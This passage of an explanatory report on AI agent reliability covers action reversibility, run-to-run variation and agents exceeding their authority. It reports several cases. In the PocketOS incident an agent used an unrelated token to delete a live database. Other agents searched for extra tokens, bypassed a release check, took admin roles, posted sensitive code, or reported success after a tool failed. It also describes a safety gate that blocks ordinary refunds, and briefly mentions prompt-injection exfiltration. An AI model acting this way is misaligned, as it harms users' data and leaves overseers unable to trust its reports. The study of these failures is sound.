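
When both edits were on the same line, the merge also left the file unchanged. The results were the same for all four versions of the test file.

In the test on SQLite, a common database program, a tool created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo step then deleted the table. This returned the database to its original state but erased the colleague's row. A check that compared only the first and last states would have counted this as a successful recovery.

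For Git, the version-control program that most programmers use, the tool's documentation suggests undoing a commit (a saved set of changes) with a command that moves the branch back by one commit. In one test, a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, so the command took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on the disk. In another test, the agent committed while a merge was pending, and the undo command restored the files but lost Git's record of the unfinished merge.

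Waghmare and Sufi's tests show that an error becomes harder to undo as it ages. An hour after a bad edit, the saved copy may be all the shop needs, but after a week staff have built on the bad version, and restoring the copy would throw their work away. The tests can't show how often recovery fails in real use, because the cases were chosen to probe particular claims about recovery and no two edits happened at once.

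### Rolling back beliefs and rolling back the world

An agent that changes course can discard its reasoning much more easily than it can undo its actions. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) splits an agent's state into a pair (E, W). E is the agent's context, including the results it has gathered and the conclusions it has written down. W is the state of the outside world. The harness can always roll back E by cutting the context off at an earlier point, but it can roll back W only as far as the agent's actions can be reversed.

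Suppose the shop tells the agent halfway through a job to replace the lamp instead of refunding it. The harness can immediately remove the refund plan from the context. But if the refund has already gone out, the customer still has the money, and the model will continue as if the refund had never happened unless the harness adds back to the context that it was sent.

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. An idempotent action, in their usage, leaves W unchanged, like reading a file. A reversible action has an exact inverse that restores W to its previous state. A compensable action has no inverse, but a further action can bring W to an acceptable state. For an irreversible action, no such compensation exists or it would take too many resources.

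They conclude from this that reversibility limits an agent's flexibility, which is their main claim. If a user's new instructions conflict with a compensable action the agent has already taken, adapting will carry some penalty. If they conflict with an irreversible one, no agent can satisfy them in full, however good its model. This adds little as a theorem, since each case follows almost directly from the definition of its class. It is more useful as advice to tool developers, who can add a cancel function to a payment system or move the irreversible step to the end of the job.

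Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible. For the refund agent the ratio is one third, because only its tool for reading orders counts. They infer that at least two thirds of its actions will carry unavoidable costs if plans change. That follows only if the agent uses the other tools, on average, at least as often as it reads orders. If it reads ten orders for every refund it pays, the share of its actions that carry such costs will be much lower.

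The same paper tests a rule for handling new instructions partway through a job. The harness finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them, returns to the point just before it, and keeps all the work done up to then. In simulated jobs such as planning an event, with DeepSeek-V3 as the model, this scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run. Undoing everything and starting again scored about the same, 3.17, but discarded 11.41 steps. However, the simulated tools came labelled with their classes, and Sufi's review suggests that labelling is the hard part with real tools.

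### A graded score, and what it blocks

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, score each action between 0 and 1. Before a call that would change something, their software searches a hand-written catalogue for steps that would reverse it. An exact inverse scores close to 1, and a compensating step loses part of its score for costs such as a cancellation fee. Actions that use something up for good or have effects outside the system score 0. The weakest step then sets the score of the whole sequence π:

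φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over every step u in π

If three steps score 1, 0.86 and 0, the sequence scores 0. The software blocks any call that scores below 0.80 or has no complete set of steps for undoing it.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task reward, which measures how well the agent did what the task required, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on airline tasks. Most retail results got worse, and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The calls that POLAR blocked most often for that model were returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are ordinary customer requests, so a gate like this could stop a retail agent from doing its job.

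Even the airline gains may owe little to the search for ways to undo actions. In one variant, Kang and colleagues restricted the catalogue to exact inverses. The airline's tools had none, so the software refused almost every change. That variant gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Reward also doesn't measure how much harm the refusals prevented. A low score is a good reason to check a call more closely, but it doesn't show whether the customer is owed the money.

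### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database, hosted by a company called Railway. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and a Railway engineer, Abdelwahab, gave another in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane dates the deletion to a Friday afternoon, and the AI Incident Database dates it to April 24, which was a Friday.

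| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. |
| Moments later | It searched for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. |
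| The deletion, 9 seconds | The agent sent one request. Railway's system deleted the volume that held the live database, along with the backups on the same volume. |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerted Railway's chief executive publicly on X, who replied that this should not have been possible. |
| Saturday | Drivers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. |
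| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. |
| Sunday | Railway recovered the data. |

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both companies confirmed the recovery, which took about 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) says the data was restored "apparently in full". Accounts based on Crane's first post can therefore mislead. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026), for example, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but the 30 hours in Crane's post is the time since the deletion, and customers were already working from the old backup by then. The full outage was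 probably shorter, but the recent bookings were missing for about two days.

PocketOS needed Railway to undo the deletion. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. A copy existed, so the first condition for restoration was met, but the second was not, because PocketOS couldn't write the copy back without Railway's help. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms this was R3, recovery through an outside process, though for most of that weekend Crane could not tell it from R4.

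Whether the deletion could be undone also depended on how the agent made it. A person who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API, so the same request from the same agent is now much easier to reverse, without any change to the model.

The recovery didn't undo everything either. The rental firms had already spent a Saturday facing customers they couldn't look up. Any bookings they had entered in the three-month-old copy would also have been missing from the recovered database, so someone would have had to merge the two.

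Sometimes the customer holds the spare copy. In a case that didn't involve AI, Google Cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian fund that had backups elsewhere, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*. In other cases, a good copy may not exist. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work on a finished season.

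### Hard cases

Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi would call it R4, because the recipient now has the content. Which classification makes more sense depends on the email. A second email clears up the misunderstanding if the agent told a customer to expect £40 and the refund is £30, but it achieves very little if the agent sent the customer somebody else's home address. tianpan.co's *The Write Side of the Agent* (2026) notes that a sender may be able to recall a message within seconds or minutes, but not once it has been delivered.

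**A deleted public post.** If the agent publishes something by mistake, the shop can take the post down, but people who read it still know what it contained and may have kept copies. The third condition therefore fails even though the page is back to its earlier state. Deleting a post that the shop wanted to keep is usually easier to repair. If the shop has a saved copy, it can publish the post again, though it may lose the replies.

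Suppose an agent sells 1,000 shares at $50 by mistake. The owner can buy the same number back, but if the price has risen to $53, this costs an extra $3,000 plus fees, and nobody could have known that amount when the agent sold. R2 requires a limited, knowable cost. A mistaken trade may meet that requirement if someone notices it within seconds, but may not if nobody notices for a week.

An agent can't take back a secret it has disclosed. The owner of a leaked password can change it, which makes the leaked copy useless but doesn't reverse anything an intruder has already done. If the agent leaks a customer's medical history, there is nothing to change. Opening a web page can also disclose a secret, though less obviously, because whoever runs the site receives the page's address, which can contain a customer's details.

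For that reason, once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any later call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs that included prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a page or message as an instruction. In 29 runs where the attack had succeeded, they could identify the action responsible. Their rule would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule covering only calls that change something would have paused 18. The other 11 would have been paused only because their rule treats web visits as possible disclosures.

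Many small edits can be hard to undo together even when each is reversible by itself. Suppose an agent corrects 300 product records in an afternoon while staff and customers keep using them, and the shop has the old version of every record. If each edit has an independent 1% chance that later work will depend on it, the probability of cleanly undoing all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. POLAR's rule of scoring a sequence by its weakest step doesn't account for this. Its scores aren't probabilities, but 300 edits that each score 0.99 also score 0.99 together, well above the threshold.

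### Are irreversible actions too rare to matter?

Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample appeared irreversible, so one could argue that engineers should worry about something else. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 21.5% of tools R4, but this is consistent with that argument because an agent may have a dangerous tool and seldom use it.

At a rate of 0.8%, a company running 1,000 agents that each make 200 calls a day would take 1,600 irreversible actions daily. If 1% of those are mistakes, the company makes 16 mistakes a day that it can't undo. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a job of 10 calls would have about an 8% chance of including at least one, and a job of 100 calls about 55%. In practice they are probably concentrated in jobs like the refund agent's, which sends an email every time.

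The share also doesn't measure how much each error costs. If errors are spread evenly across actions, r in the loss formula is 0.992, and unrecoverable errors account for more than half the loss once the average one costs over 124 times as much as a repair (0.992 ÷ 0.008). With repairs at $5, that threshold is $620. A confusing email to a customer costs much less than that, but a deleted season of television costs far more. Anthropic acknowledges that a single error among these rare actions can have significant consequences.

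Classifying calls one at a time can also give misleading results. Anthropic's researchers could not reconstruct how individual calls on the public API combined over time, so they would have classified each of 300 interdependent edits as reversible, even if the whole set was hard to undo. A deletion, on the other hand, may look permanent even though the hosting company has a copy.

The objection is a good argument against treating every action as dangerous. How much reviewing people have to do depends on the kind of work and on where the approval rule begins. If only eight calls in a thousand are irreversible, approving just those should take little effort. Waghmare and Sufi tested a broader rule, which required approval from R2 upwards, by replaying 1,209 runs without attacks, most of them simulated customer service. It would have paused 1,904 of the 8,761 calls, or 22%. Of the 770 runs in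 which the agent succeeded at its task, only 119 would have finished without a pause.

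## Why the same agent can behave differently each time

Waghmare and Sufi tested their approval rule on recorded runs, which contain the same calls on every replay. If the agents attempted those tasks again, some of the calls would probably change.

Programmers normally assume that the same program, given the same input, produces the same result. Software that depends on timing, for example, can break this assumption, but it holds often enough for engineers to rely on it. If the shop's nightly script pays the wrong amount on an order, a programmer can reproduce the error by running the script again on the same data, then check that a fix works. When an agent pays the wrong amount, the error may not recur on the second run. A passed test is also weaker evidence for an agent, because it shows that the agent can do the task but not that it will do it next time.

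### Where the variation comes from

The most direct source is sampling, the random draw that picks each token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a support agent choosing its first step. The model assigns a raw score z to each candidate token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability is spread across the possible actions. In the example, the scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. At T = 1 these scores become probabilities of 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so in more than a third of runs the agent starts with something other than looking up the order. At T = 0.5 it looks up the order first 87% of the time.

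A developer can remove the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the highest-scoring token. Even then, two runs can differ because computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the order of the additions depends on the batch's size. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the scores slightly, and if two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the software takes.

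Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again alongside other traffic. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but soon after the first difference they had little in common. Providers can prevent this by enforcing a fixed order of additions, but doing so slows the system. In one test, a single request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of a batch of eleven from 931 tokens a second to 415. *LLM-42* proposes a faster method that rechecks only the requests that need repeatable output.

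Even a repeatable model would give different answers if its input changed. The refund agent's context includes the order record, the policy text that the harness retrieved and the results of earlier calls. Between two runs, a clerk may have edited the order, or a slow payment provider may have caused a timeout and a retry. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the random numbers does not stop a database or web page from changing. To repeat a run exactly, an engineer also has to record and restore all of these inputs.

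The agent loop then magnifies small differences, because each output becomes part of the next input. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. In one task, an agent had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero began with 93 identical tokens. The first continued "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second continued "Let me check the Django source code", searched the whole folder, found the right place and passed.

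Setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random draw, delayed the first difference between runs in these experiments but didn't prevent it. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56. Temperature zero also cut that model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the two harnesses, while another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well with or without it.

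Not every difference between runs matters. An agent may read the policy before the order on Monday and after it on Tuesday, yet pay the same £40 both times. The shop mainly needs to know how often the outcome changes.

### Average success and consistency

Suppose the shop tests two agents on 100 refund requests, running each request ten times, and both agents succeed 50% of the time. Agent A gets the same 50 requests right every time and the other 50 wrong every time, while Agent B gets each request right in five of its ten tries.

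Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference with a consistency score:

C = average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks

Here p̂ is the share of tries in which the agent succeeded at a given task. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.

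An engineer can work around agent A's failures. The engineer might find that all fifty involve orders with a discount code. A few lines in the harness can then send those orders to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. The engineer can also reproduce the failures, which makes them easier to fix. Agent B's failures have no such pattern, so the clerk would have to check every refund.

This works only if the failing requests share a feature the harness can detect beforehand, and if future requests resemble the tested ones. Otherwise agent A will get every discounted order wrong until somebody notices. An agent that is always wrong also scores 1 on C, so C is of little use without the success rate.

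Real agents vary in much the same way. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Each agent tried every task 20 times, and a program checked whether the records ended up in the right state.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never passed |
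|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but Astra resembles agent A and Kimi-K3 is closer to agent B. Astra passed 231 tasks every time, compared with only 68 for Kimi-K3. But Astra also failed 147 tasks every time, compared with 31 for Kimi-K3.

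### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its tries are independent, then over k tries:

- the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- the chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ

Benchmarks use pass@k for the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k for the chance that it succeeds in all k. An agent with a 90% chance of success per try is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, but has only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding in all eight.

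Pass@k is useful when someone can pick out the good attempt. A programmer can have an agent write eight versions of a fix and keep one that passes the tests. But if eight customers ask for refunds, the agent gets one attempt at each request, and there is a 57% chance that it mishandles at least one.

The calculation has to start from each task's own success rate. Agent A has a 50% chance of getting a randomly chosen request right eight times in a row, and agent B about 0.4%. Raising their shared average of 50% to the eighth power gives 0.4% for both, which is far too low for agent A. Similarly, raising 66.5% to the 20th power gives about 0.03%, yet Claude Opus 5 passed 47.5% of Li and colleagues' tasks all 20 times.

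### Errors over many steps

The same arithmetic applies within a single task. If a job needs 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets them all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the chance falls below half at 69 steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasises that, by the same formula, a small improvement in per-step reliability can make much longer jobs feasible. If each step succeeds with probability p, an agent can complete ln 0.5 / ln p steps with a 50% chance of success. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases that number from about 69 to about 693.

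Both calculations assume that one wrong step ruins the job, which is often false. If an agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and a 100-step job succeeds 82% of the time. It is doubtful that agents recover that well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents seldom noticed their own mistakes and often never recovered from the first one.

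The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose 95 runs in 100 contain no errors and the other five, which start from a misread policy, contain 20 errors each. The average is still one error per 100 steps, but 95% of the runs succeed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a similar pattern, in which runs tend to either go well or go badly wrong. It treats independent errors as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed.

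Dependence between steps can also make long tasks harder than the baseline suggests. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the baseline predicts about 33% on tasks roughly four times as long, but the model succeeded on only 22.2%. The paper attributes the gap to agents' tendency to persist with a wrong call or hypothesis. The decline isn't always so steep, since three of the ten models succeeded on at least 79% of the longest tasks.

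So for a job of any length, 37% is a starting estimate that could be too high or too low. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests using departures from such a baseline as evidence. If an agent's risk of failure rises during a job, errors are probably accumulating.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University treat reliability as separate from average performance, an idea they took from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing. They divide reliability into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics.

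| Dimension | Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result under the same conditions? | Five runs of each task | Modest for all models. Agents chose similar kinds of action each time but in varying order. |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change slightly? | Five rewordings of each task, random tool faults and changed data formats | Most models coped with faults and formats. Rewording caused some of them more trouble. |
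| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing | Recent models' confidence matches their average success better, but often doesn't separate successes from failures. |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how serious are the breaches? | A language model looked for violations in the customer-service runs | Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. |

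The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the study used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. The temperature was set to zero wherever the model allowed it, so agents in real deployments may vary more.

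Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy over those two years. The overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve the same task. The researchers report safety separately because an average would hide rare disasters.

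An earlier draft used a faulty version of the consistency score. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a web page with the full results, the old formula overestimated the spread between runs, so any task with mixed results scored zero. An agent that passed a task four times out of five now scores 0.36 instead of 0. The correction can only raise a score, and the researchers kept their main conclusion.

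That conclusion depends partly on the scale. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for getting the same outcome each time, presumably because it fails most tasks every time. Because an agent that fails five tasks in six already scores 0.69 overall, reliability has less room to rise than accuracy. The finding that agents often fail to repeat a task they can solve is more robust, since it doesn't depend on comparing two scales.

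In *New Paper*, a blog post about the draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slower progress in reliability could still be fast. If the trend they measured continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be as hard as the last. They also agree with the objection that a sufficiently accurate agent would be reliable anyway, but say that unattended, high-stakes work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy.

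### Measurements of newer models

The newest models in the Princeton study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. Li and colleagues' results suggest that consistency can improve quickly between model generations. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol had mixed results on about two thirds of the tasks or more, while GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only a quarter, even though its average was lower. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 70 tasks all 20 times, and Opus 5 passed 241. These results come from only one benchmark. Its simulated customers also worded their replies differently from run to run, so the results reflect robustness to wording as well as consistency.

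More recent tests still show a large gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) had agents spend a simulated workday as an employee whose colleagues were played by other models. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Of the 94 tasks for which it had three graded runs, it passed 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. In one task, it correctly rearranged a television schedule in all three runs, but in two of them it also offered an advertiser a slot that a manager hadn't yet approved.

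Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models, including an earlier version of Astra, had failed during development. The gap would probably be smaller on an unselected sample of office work. Even so, if this agent were given the same task every day, it would succeed on some days and fail on others for about a third of these tasks.

Consistency is hard to measure. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five tries, but failed half of them on another try. On the same 50 tasks, the share with varying scores ranged from 18% for one model to 46% for another. But on a larger set that included those 50, only 25.3% of the second model's tasks varied. Overall scores also vary. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, agents' best and worst scores over ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a developer comparing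 two versions needs to run each more than once.

### Networks, hardware and people are unpredictable too

Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Banks move money correctly even though networks lose messages and disks fail. One could therefore argue that agents pose no new engineering problem.

The methods that make this possible rely on three properties of the errors. Engineers can specify the errors in advance; for example, a message may arrive damaged or not arrive at all. They can detect them, for instance with a checksum, a number calculated from the message that no longer matches if the contents change. And they can often treat failures as independent, because two disks in different buildings, for example, rarely fail together. These properties may not fully apply to agents' errors.

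The shop can write rules for some errors. No refund should exceed the price of the order, no order should get two full refunds, and every refunded order should be within the 30-day limit. Ordinary code can enforce all three rules. But if the agent mistakes a scratch in a customer's photo for a crack, the £40 refund breaks none of them. To write a rule for that error, the shop would need a program that judges photos, which is the job it gave the agent.

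A failed agent run often looks finished, whereas a lost network message can be detected with a timer. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed at least one record and ended with a normal closing message. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. Some agents report success even after a tool returns an error. One agent tried to upgrade an employee's access to an internal system, but the tool refused because the employee already had a lower level of access. The agent replied that it had updated the access.

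An agent's own confidence is a weak sign of whether it succeeded. For a randomly chosen success and failure in the Princeton study, the chance that the agent had been more confident about the success ranged from 54% to 75%, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. Another model may also miss the failures. When Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its workday well, without giving them the checklist, four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs.

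Checks on the final state work better because they compare the records with what should be there. Li and colleagues could run such checks because they had already written the correct answer for every task. A shop usually has no prewritten answers, but it can still compare a refund with the order.

GPT-6 Astra's failures cluster on particular tasks. It failed all 20 tries on 147 of the 507 tasks. If every try of every task had the same independent 42% chance of failure, it would fail a given task 20 times in a row about once in 40 million. A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor backup on those 147 tasks. Errors within a run are connected too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues planted wrong outputs in a model's history and found that its later answers became less accurate.

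The comparison with people is closer. Clerks also make errors that nobody listed in advance, fail to notice them, and pick up the same misunderstanding from the same training. There is also no good evidence that agents are less consistent than people. Barres and colleagues had professionals do some of the same simulated workdays, and those working alone passed 6.2% of them. The test was harsh, because they worked in an unfamiliar company with a clock running at eight times normal speed, and it didn't measure whether a person would do the same thing on a second attempt.

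Companies manage human error with training, spending limits and second signatures, and they can apply versions of all three to agents. But ten copies of an agent that share a model and a prompt are more likely to make the same mistake than ten clerks, who may interpret an unclear refund policy in different ways or ask the manager what it means. The copies can also repeat the mistake across thousands of orders before anyone sees a complaint.

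## Judgement about what the user has authorised

Programmers normally decide in advance what a program will do and where it will stop. When policies are unclear, an agent has to work out part of this during the job, from whatever the user wrote.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, a branch is a separate line of work on a project, and it can exist on a programmer's own computer, a shared server or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

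Anyone writing a script for this job would have had to choose between the computer and the server and define "old" as a number of days. The agent could act on the request even though nobody had made those choices.

### Why a misjudgement isn't a bug

If a script deletes the wrong branches, an engineer can look for the line that caused it. In the agent's case, the command was valid and the software around the model worked as designed. The agent caused the error by misinterpreting four words, and a new colleague might have misinterpreted them too.

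Rewording the request, requiring approval for deletions or removing the agent's access to the server may prevent a repeat. But there is no faulty line of code to correct, so the engineer can't show that the agent will interpret the next vague request correctly.

Testing is harder too, because careful readers don't always agree on what the user authorised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, had a person and a language model judge the same 100 test runs. The two agreed every time on whether the agent had finished its task, but disagreed three times on whether it had exceeded its authority. In one of those three runs, the user had asked the agent to send their performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The person thought this went beyond "dates", while the model treated the extra details as context.

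### Exact permissions and ordinary language

Many companies use role-based access control to control what staff and programs can do. An administrator gives a role permissions, such as "may issue refunds of up to £100", and assigns the role to a person or program. The system then allows or refuses each request based on those permissions, so anyone who reads them can predict the outcome.

The instruction "Refund customers whose goods arrived damaged" also grants authority, but its limits are less exact. It leaves unclear whether a scratch counts as damage, or whether a crushed box does if the lamp inside is fine.

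Exact permissions can't easily replace such instructions. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, notes that companies grant permissions by role and seldom change them, while they assign work by task and may change it hourly. Among staff, custom and review govern actions that the permissions allow but the assignment doesn't include. When an agent works without confirmation, such actions are largely left to the model's judgement.

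### What instructions leave open

Zhang and colleagues list five ways a principal's own instructions or settings can lead an agent to overstep. The shop examples are illustrative.

| Problem | At the online shop |
|---|---|
| The scope is vague | "Sort out the lamp complaints" doesn't say whether the agent may pay refunds. |
| A phrase has two meanings | "Refund Tuesday's customers" could mean those who ordered on Tuesday or those who complained on Tuesday. |
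| An old instruction seems to apply still | The manager extended the refund period for a sale that has since ended. |
| Two goals conflict and neither has priority | The agent should settle every complaint today and keep refunds under £500, but the complaints add up to £700. |
| Two sources of authority conflict | A setting requires approval above £100, but today's message says to clear the queue without asking. |

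Gaps like these are common in real work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 27% of the episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and 44% of those misreadings followed from an underspecified instruction. For example, one developer who asked for pagination wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls.

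### Overeager actions, honest mistakes and hijacking

An agent's action is overeager when it is meant to help with a legitimate task but goes beyond what the principal authorised. Anthropic's log includes a case in which an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another case, a check blocked a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic also describes an agent that was meant to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control.

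An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what an action will affect. When a user wrote "cancel my job", an agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have been somebody else's. The deletion of 48,218 files was also an honest mistake, because the agent was wrong about what its script would affect.

An agent can also overstep because a prompt injection has hijacked it. Anthropic lists a fourth possibility, a model pursuing its own goal, but said when it described the system that it wasn't seeing this in practice.

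These types need different remedies. Showing the agent who owns each job might have prevented the mistake on the cluster. It wouldn't have stopped the search for tokens, because that agent may have understood that the tokens belonged to other tasks. Overeager actions are also hard to spot, since each step looks like ordinary problem-solving.

The types can overlap. Anthropic counts an agent's deletion of branches on a server as overeager, though it also says the agent misinterpreted the instruction.

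### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench, published in October 2026, to measure how often agents overstep their authority. They started with 44 real cases, drawn from forums, news reports, policy documents and research, in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. For each case they recorded the instruction, what would count as completing the task and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. They then created 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent.

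In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. During a test run, the agent overstepped this permission by using the user's account to post a reply that contained sensitive code. It then reported the correct fix.

The agents could complete each task without overstepping, but nothing blocked them from overstepping. They could also ask a simulated user questions. Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) attempted every task in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort. That makes 24 combinations and 6,864 runs.

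Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both run at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Agents also exceeded their authority in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task, so completion did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its limits.

Extra reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% with more reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

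Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with each combination. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three. If every run had carried the same independent 19.2% risk, about 47% of the sets would have included an overstep. Oversteps therefore seem to cluster on particular pairings of agent and task, which should make them easier to find in testing.

Agents that consulted the simulated user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. It doesn't prove that asking prevents oversteps, because the agents chose when to ask. They might be more likely both to ask about a limit and to respect it when it is easy to notice. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, since it was scripted to refuse every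 overstep the agent proposed.

In 68.4% of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked a question and overstepped, the agent asked its first question only after its first overstep.

### When the prompt states the limit

To grade a run, a tester has to know what the agent was allowed to do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that writing those limits into the prompt can change the result. Its benchmark, OverEager-Gen, came out in May 2026.

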